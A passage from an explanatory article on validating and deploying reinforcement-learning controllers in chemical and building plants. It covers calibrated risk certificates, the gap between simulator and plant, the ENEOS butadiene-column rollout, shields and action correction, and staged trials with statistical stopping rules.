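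The method first searches for conditions in which the policy begins to fail, concentrating its simulations near the boundary between success and failure and on conditions that the contract makes likely. This search took 152 simulations, compared with 185 to 320 for competing methods. A neural network then predicts the policy's risk from the results.

To find out how far to trust that prediction, the researchers tried the network on about 500 other policies that they had already tested in fresh simulations. The prediction's error is 0 for a safe policy and 1 minus the predicted risk for an unsafe one. They sorted the errors and took the one that about 90 percent of the policies did not exceed as a safety margin. The rule for a new policy is then:

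- deploy if the predicted risk plus the margin is at most 5 percent
- do not deploy if the predicted risk alone is above 5 percent
- otherwise abstain, and leave the fallback controller in charge.

With 500 calibration policies, this margin is zero if fewer than 50 of them are unsafe, so the rule uses the network's prediction unadjusted. If 50 or more unsafe policies have a predicted risk below 95 percent, the margin exceeds 5 percent and the rule can't deploy anything. The method is therefore useful only if unsafe policies are uncommon or the network assigns nearly all of them a very high risk.

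The researchers tested the method on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, a simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 21 possible disturbances. On average, 4.4 percent of the deployed policies failed, compared with 8.6 percent for the best competing method. The method gave a definite answer, either approval or refusal, for 88.6 percent of policies. Without the option to abstain, the failure rate rose to 16.4 percent.

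The guarantee is weaker than these results. It keeps the probability that a policy is both deployed and unsafe at or below 10 percent. If the rule deployed 200 policies out of 1,000, 100 of those 200 could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the new policy is *exchangeable* with the calibration policies, as if all were drawn at random from the same pool. The researchers made their pool by training with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random starting points. A policy from an outside vendor, or the best of a vendor's 20 attempts, doesn't come from that pool. Even for policies that do, the guarantee holds only on average, so the error rate could be well above 10 percent for one combination of settings and close to zero for the rest.

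The fallback is worth testing too. *DEPLOY-RL* falls back on a cautious form of model predictive control, a conventional method that plans ahead using a model of the process. A version with less cautious limits failed 11.2 percent of the time in the same comparison.

### The gap between simulator and plant

Neither certificate covers the difference between the simulator and the real plant. Suppose a policy fails in 5 of 10,000 simulated shifts, which gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 0.1 percent on its failure rate. On the real column, the drain valve sticks on 2 percent of shifts, but the simulator doesn't include this fault. If the policy fails whenever the valve sticks, its real failure rate is about 2 percent, or 20 times the limit. Running a million more simulated shifts would estimate the failure rate in the simulator more precisely, but the estimate would still leave out the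 sticking valve.

In general,

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + D,

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the plant give to any event during a shift. D can be large even when the simulator looks excellent. If the simulated and real responses differ by at most 0.1 percentage points in any one minute, D can still reach 38 percentage points over 480 minutes. Nobody can measure D directly for a policy that has never run on the plant.

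Engineers can compare the simulator with production records. *DEPLOY-RL* did this for the paper machine, checking how often each reading occurred, how readings changed over time, and how the machine responded to sudden adjustments. But the records come from the old controller, so they are least informative about situations that only the new policy would create.

The certificate weakened quickly as actual conditions moved away from the contract. At a 10 percent difference, the share of deployed policies that failed rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent. At 30 percent, it reached 19.4 percent, or 9.2 percent with regular recalibration. The researchers present their method as one check in a longer process and recommend running an approved policy in *shadow mode*, where it receives live readings but moves no valves. *CORE-RL* also still needs a test in a real deployment.

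### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented industrial deployment closed this gap with a long series of trials. The most detailed account is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa sponsored the article, and Sakura spoke at Yokogawa's conference. Joint statements from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa support most of the account, but both companies wanted the project to succeed.

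According to Sakura, the plant looked for a process that operators still adjusted often and left alone the control loops that already worked well. It chose a column where operators moved two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global says the training simulator was built from plant data, while a joint statement by Yokogawa (2022) and JSR, which then owned the plant, mentions design information.

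Engineers then reviewed the policy's behavior on past and live data. They asked whether it was stable, what it would have done when problems occurred, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers couldn't explain its behavior or see a clear energy benefit, they went back to training the policy.

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reviewed a policy for factory air compressors by giving it invented situations, some of them extreme. They checked whether it switched the compressors on at sensible points as the pressure and expected demand changed. The policy used about 4 percent less energy than the installed controller, but they still want more research on rare and adversarial conditions before anyone uses such policies where safety is critical.

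In the next stage at Yokkaichi, which lasted six months, operators entered by hand the recommendations they accepted. Such a stage tests the policy on the real column with little danger, but the results depend on the operators as well as the policy. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, six months would produce about 17,500. If operators refused only 1 percent, the trial would provide no evidence about the effects of 175 of the most worrying recommendations, which a policy in sole control would have carried out. The published accounts don't report how many recommendations the operators refused.

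The controller then ran autonomously for 35 days in January and February 2022, with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. Those 105 eight-hour shifts show with 95 percent confidence only that such problems occur on fewer than about 3 percent of shifts. The trial also took place entirely in winter. Over the following year, the controller ran in outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years. According to Sakura, it had no problems related to the model in that time. If there were also no serious failures, their rate is probably below one every 16 months. This is a much tighter bound than the 35 days gave, but it is still far above the failure rates that safety standards allow.

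It isn't entirely clear which policy produced this record. In their 2023 joint statement, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials say one benefit was that the same control model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown. But in a later account, Yokogawa describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. Because the new version is a different policy, the trial is only indirect evidence about it.

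The 40 percent cut in steam use applies only to the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote to the 2023 statement. If that was a quarter of the column's steam, for example, the total saving would be 10 percent. Yokogawa also made the comparison with an earlier period of manual control, so other changes at the plant may have contributed to the cut.

Throughout the project, the team assumed that the policy might be wrong. Rule-based limits restricted its valve settings. The control system's alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which automatically block an action or shut equipment down when conditions are unsafe. The companies had also planned how to respond if the policy malfunctioned. Sakura said the key principle was that the AI was never the only safety barrier.

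Even with an interlock, the policy's quality matters because it affects how often the interlock has to act. The shutdown device described earlier fails once in 1,000 activations. If operators cause one activation a year, the expected time between accidents is 1,000 years, but if a policy causes one a week, it falls to 19 years. A trial should therefore count every activation, including those that end harmlessly.

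Aramco's Fadhili gas plant introduced its controllers in three phases. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial reductions of 10 to 15 percent in the plant's use of steam and in its use of amine, the chemical that removes acid gases. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time.

### Alternating days in two cooling systems

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes another deployment, with a stronger comparison. DeepMind, Google and the building equipment company Trane ran live experiments on the machines that chill water for a university campus and for a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In one of their methods, the learned controller and Trane's existing one alternated days. Both then faced similar weather, so a difference in energy use was more likely to come from the controllers. The learned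 controller used about 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the other building.

The controller learned from the existing controller's logs. Every five minutes, it considered 100,000 possible combinations of settings, all within fixed limits. For each one, several neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 other quantities, such as temperatures that had to stay within a range. The controller discarded any combination for which

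average prediction + α × disagreement among the networks > allowed limit,

where α sets the degree of caution. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for disagreement, and occasionally tried one about which the networks were less sure. The building's own management system then checked the settings and could change them before they reached the equipment.

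Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't guarantee future temperatures would stay within the limits, because the predictions might be wrong. They could accept this because small violations were allowed. A shop that is too warm is uncomfortable, but an operator can correct the temperature within hours.

The team also retrained the controller every day on the latest data, so the experiment measured the average performance of a learning procedure and its safeguards, not of one policy. A lower bound computed for one day's policy would not necessarily hold for the next day's. Plant operators who want a guarantee for a fixed policy would have to stop the retraining or test each new version before using it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also points out that the evidence consists of two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

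### Shields and corrected actions

Discarding settings that might break a limit is a simple form of the shielding mentioned earlier. A shield can act while the policy runs or while an algorithm is still computing the policy. Its guarantee is no more reliable than its estimate of the risk.

Galesloot and colleagues estimate that risk from the log. Besides the unsafe states, the engineer has to list the target states and which states can follow which. For each action in each state, the method then calculates a range for the probability of every possible next state:

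logged frequency ± √(ln(2/δ_T) / 2N),

where N is the number of times the log contains that action in that state and δ_T is the share of the permitted error that goes to each transition. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges and blocks any action after which even the safest behavior might not reach a target state with the required probability.

Suppose that opening the drain fully at a high level led to an unsafe state in 1 percent of 1,000 logged cases and to a normal level in the rest. With a δ_T of 0.0005, the range extends 6.4 percentage points upward, so the worst-case risk is 7.4 percent. A shield that allows a risk of 5 percent would block the action. With 10,000 cases and the same frequency, the worst-case risk would be 3 percent and the shield would allow it. The shield may therefore block useful actions because operators rarely took them.

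This shield also does not account for risks the policy has already taken. If the shield allows a 1 percent risk at every decision, a policy that takes the full risk 480 times in a shift will almost certainly reach an unsafe state. To limit the risk for a whole shift, an engineer has to set a much stricter limit for each decision or keep a running total of the risk taken.

Instead of blocking a risky action, a controller can adjust it. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, tried this on a simulated reactor that makes polymer. The reaction gives off heat, and above about 365 kelvins, some 10 to 15 degrees above the target temperatures, it can run away. They trained a neural network to predict a cost, which was the distance of the temperature and the polymer concentration from their targets. At each step,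 the controller shifts the policy's proposed action a little in the direction that lowers the predicted cost:

corrected action = proposed action − step size × slope of the predicted cost.

The network has a *convex* shape, which means that for any state of the reactor, the predicted cost has a single valley as the action varies. Following the slope downhill therefore can't lead into a false minimum. An ordinary network explained 99 percent of the variation in cost, compared with 73 percent for the convex one. But over 100 simulated runs, corrections from the convex network brought the reactor to its targets more consistently.

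The two networks' slopes for the coolant temperature often had opposite signs, so one network recommended more cooling where the other recommended less, and at least one was wrong. In a reactor prone to thermal runaway, a correction in the wrong direction may be worse than none. Durkin and colleagues offer no formal safety guarantee, and their cost function measures distance from the target, not danger. The networks' corrections can improve control, but a plant would still need an interlock with its own temperature sensor.

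Any shield or correction also changes the policy. In the earlier valve example, the new policy opened the drain with probability 0.6 and had an expected return of 0.74. If a shield blocks half of those openings and holds the valve instead, the expected return falls to 0.62, below a baseline of 0.70. Engineers should therefore add the shield first, then compute the lower bound for the policy and shield together.

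### A staged rollout with a stopping rule

A plant could combine these methods by giving the policy control in stages:

1. In shadow mode, the policy receives live readings while operators run the column. Engineers look for proposed settings that are late, unstable or out of range.
2. Operators enter the settings they accept, and record every refusal and the reason for it.
3. The policy moves the valves itself within narrow limits, on alternate days, while an operator watches.
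4. The policy takes over full time, with wider limits and the same monitoring.

Before each stage begins, plant staff should write down what would move the policy to the next stage and what would send it back to an earlier one. Otherwise, a team that has worked on a controller for 18 months will find it easy to explain away a bad week. A retrained policy should start again in shadow mode.

A single very serious event, such as an interlock activation that the policy may have caused, can be enough to stop the trial until engineers have investigated it. More common problems need a statistical rule, because even a good policy will have some. Suppose the level exceeds 90 percent on 1 percent of the operators' shifts, and the plant wants to stop the trial if this becomes much more common under the policy. The plant can use the skeptic's bets behind confidence sequences. The skeptic starts with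 $1. Each shift with a high level multiplies the skeptic's money by 5, and each other shift multiplies it by 0.96. If the money reaches $20, the plant goes back to its fallback controller.

The multipliers compare a rate of 5 percent with a rate of 1 percent, so they are 0.05/0.01 = 5 and 0.95/0.99 = 0.96. The rule amounts to a short table, so the operators don't need to calculate anything during the trial.

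| Shifts with a high level | Stop if they all occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 shifts |
| 3 | 47 shifts |
| 4 | 87 shifts |
| 5 | 127 shifts |

If shifts are independent and the policy's true rate is at most 1 percent, the chance of stopping by mistake is at most 5 percent, however long the trial lasts. If the true rate is 10 percent, the rule stops the trial after about 30 shifts on average, or ten days. If the policy only doubles the rate to 2 percent, the rule will probably never stop the trial. To detect such a small increase, a plant needs smaller multipliers and a longer trial.

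The third stage can also show whether the policy outperforms the operators. Suppose returns vary from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy's true return is 0.74 against the operators' 0.70. A normal-based test with a δ of 0.05 then needs about 78 shifts under each controller for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. At three shifts a day, the 156 shifts take 52 days, and the trial needs to be somewhat longer if shifts on the same day have similar returns.

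### Whether trials or offline statistics earn more trust

Those 52 days are a strong argument for trials. In the earlier ten-step example, even an approximate bound needed 68 years of logs for a policy that differed substantially from the old one. A trial doesn't need importance weights, a record of how operators chose their actions or an accurate simulator. It also draws on knowledge that nobody wrote down. Sakura told the conference that the long review period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. On this view, plants already know how to introduce equipment they don't fully understand, by restricting it with hard limits, keeping the interlocks and extending its authority slowly.

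The opposing view is that a trial is itself a deployment, so it needs evidence beforehand. Durkin and colleagues consider it infeasible to run partly trained policies on real production plants because of safety and cost. Supervision helps only if people notice a problem in time to correct it, which the operators at Texas City did not. Hard limits protect only against hazards that somebody foresaw. The public record of successful trials may also be too favorable, since companies have little reason to announce trials they abandon.

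The disagreement depends partly on the probability, before the trial starts, that the policy is harmful, and partly on how often supervision would prevent the harm. Candidates A and B from the earlier example both had an estimated return of 0.74, but A had a 0.1 percent probability of being harmful and B had a 16 percent probability. Suppose a harmful policy has a 50 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident within a year, and so a 6.4 percent chance within 35 days.

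| Expected loss from a 35-day trial | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Without supervision | $3,200 | $514,000 |
| Supervision prevents nine accidents in ten | $320 | $51,400 |

Supervision reduces the expected loss by a factor of 10, and choosing the candidate with better evidence reduces it by a factor of 160. Offline evidence is therefore valuable even to a plant that trusts its operators. But if failures are slow and visible enough for supervision to prevent nearly all of them, a trial of B might be worthwhile too. Supervision is harder in a hospital, because a doctor may not see that a dose was wrong until it is too late to change it.

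Each kind of evidence also answers a different question:

| Evidence | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from logs | Average return on the real plant, in the logged conditions | Actions missing from the logs, later changes, very rare accidents |
| Simulator certificate | Failure rate in the simulated conditions, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
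| Engineering review | Whether the policy responds sensibly in chosen situations | Situations that nobody thought to check |
| Shadow mode | Whether proposed settings are stable and within limits on live data | What would happen if the valves followed them |
| Operator approval | Results of the settings that operators accepted | Results of the settings they refused |
| Autonomous trial | Performance of the policy itself during the trial | Other seasons, unusual faults, very rare accidents |
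| Independent interlock | Specific hazards, whatever the policy does | Other hazards, poor performance |

A supervised trial also needs a weaker guarantee than permanent deployment, so a log that is much too small to justify deployment may be large enough to justify a trial. To replace the operators permanently, a policy with an estimated return of 0.74 needs a lower bound of 0.70, so the margin can be at most 0.04. For a trial of a few weeks, the plant might only want to rule out a return below 0.60, the threshold for a harmful policy in the earlier example. The margin can then be 0.14, which takes about one-twelfth as many trajectories. Narrow limits on the policy further reduce the data needed, because they keep it close to the old one.
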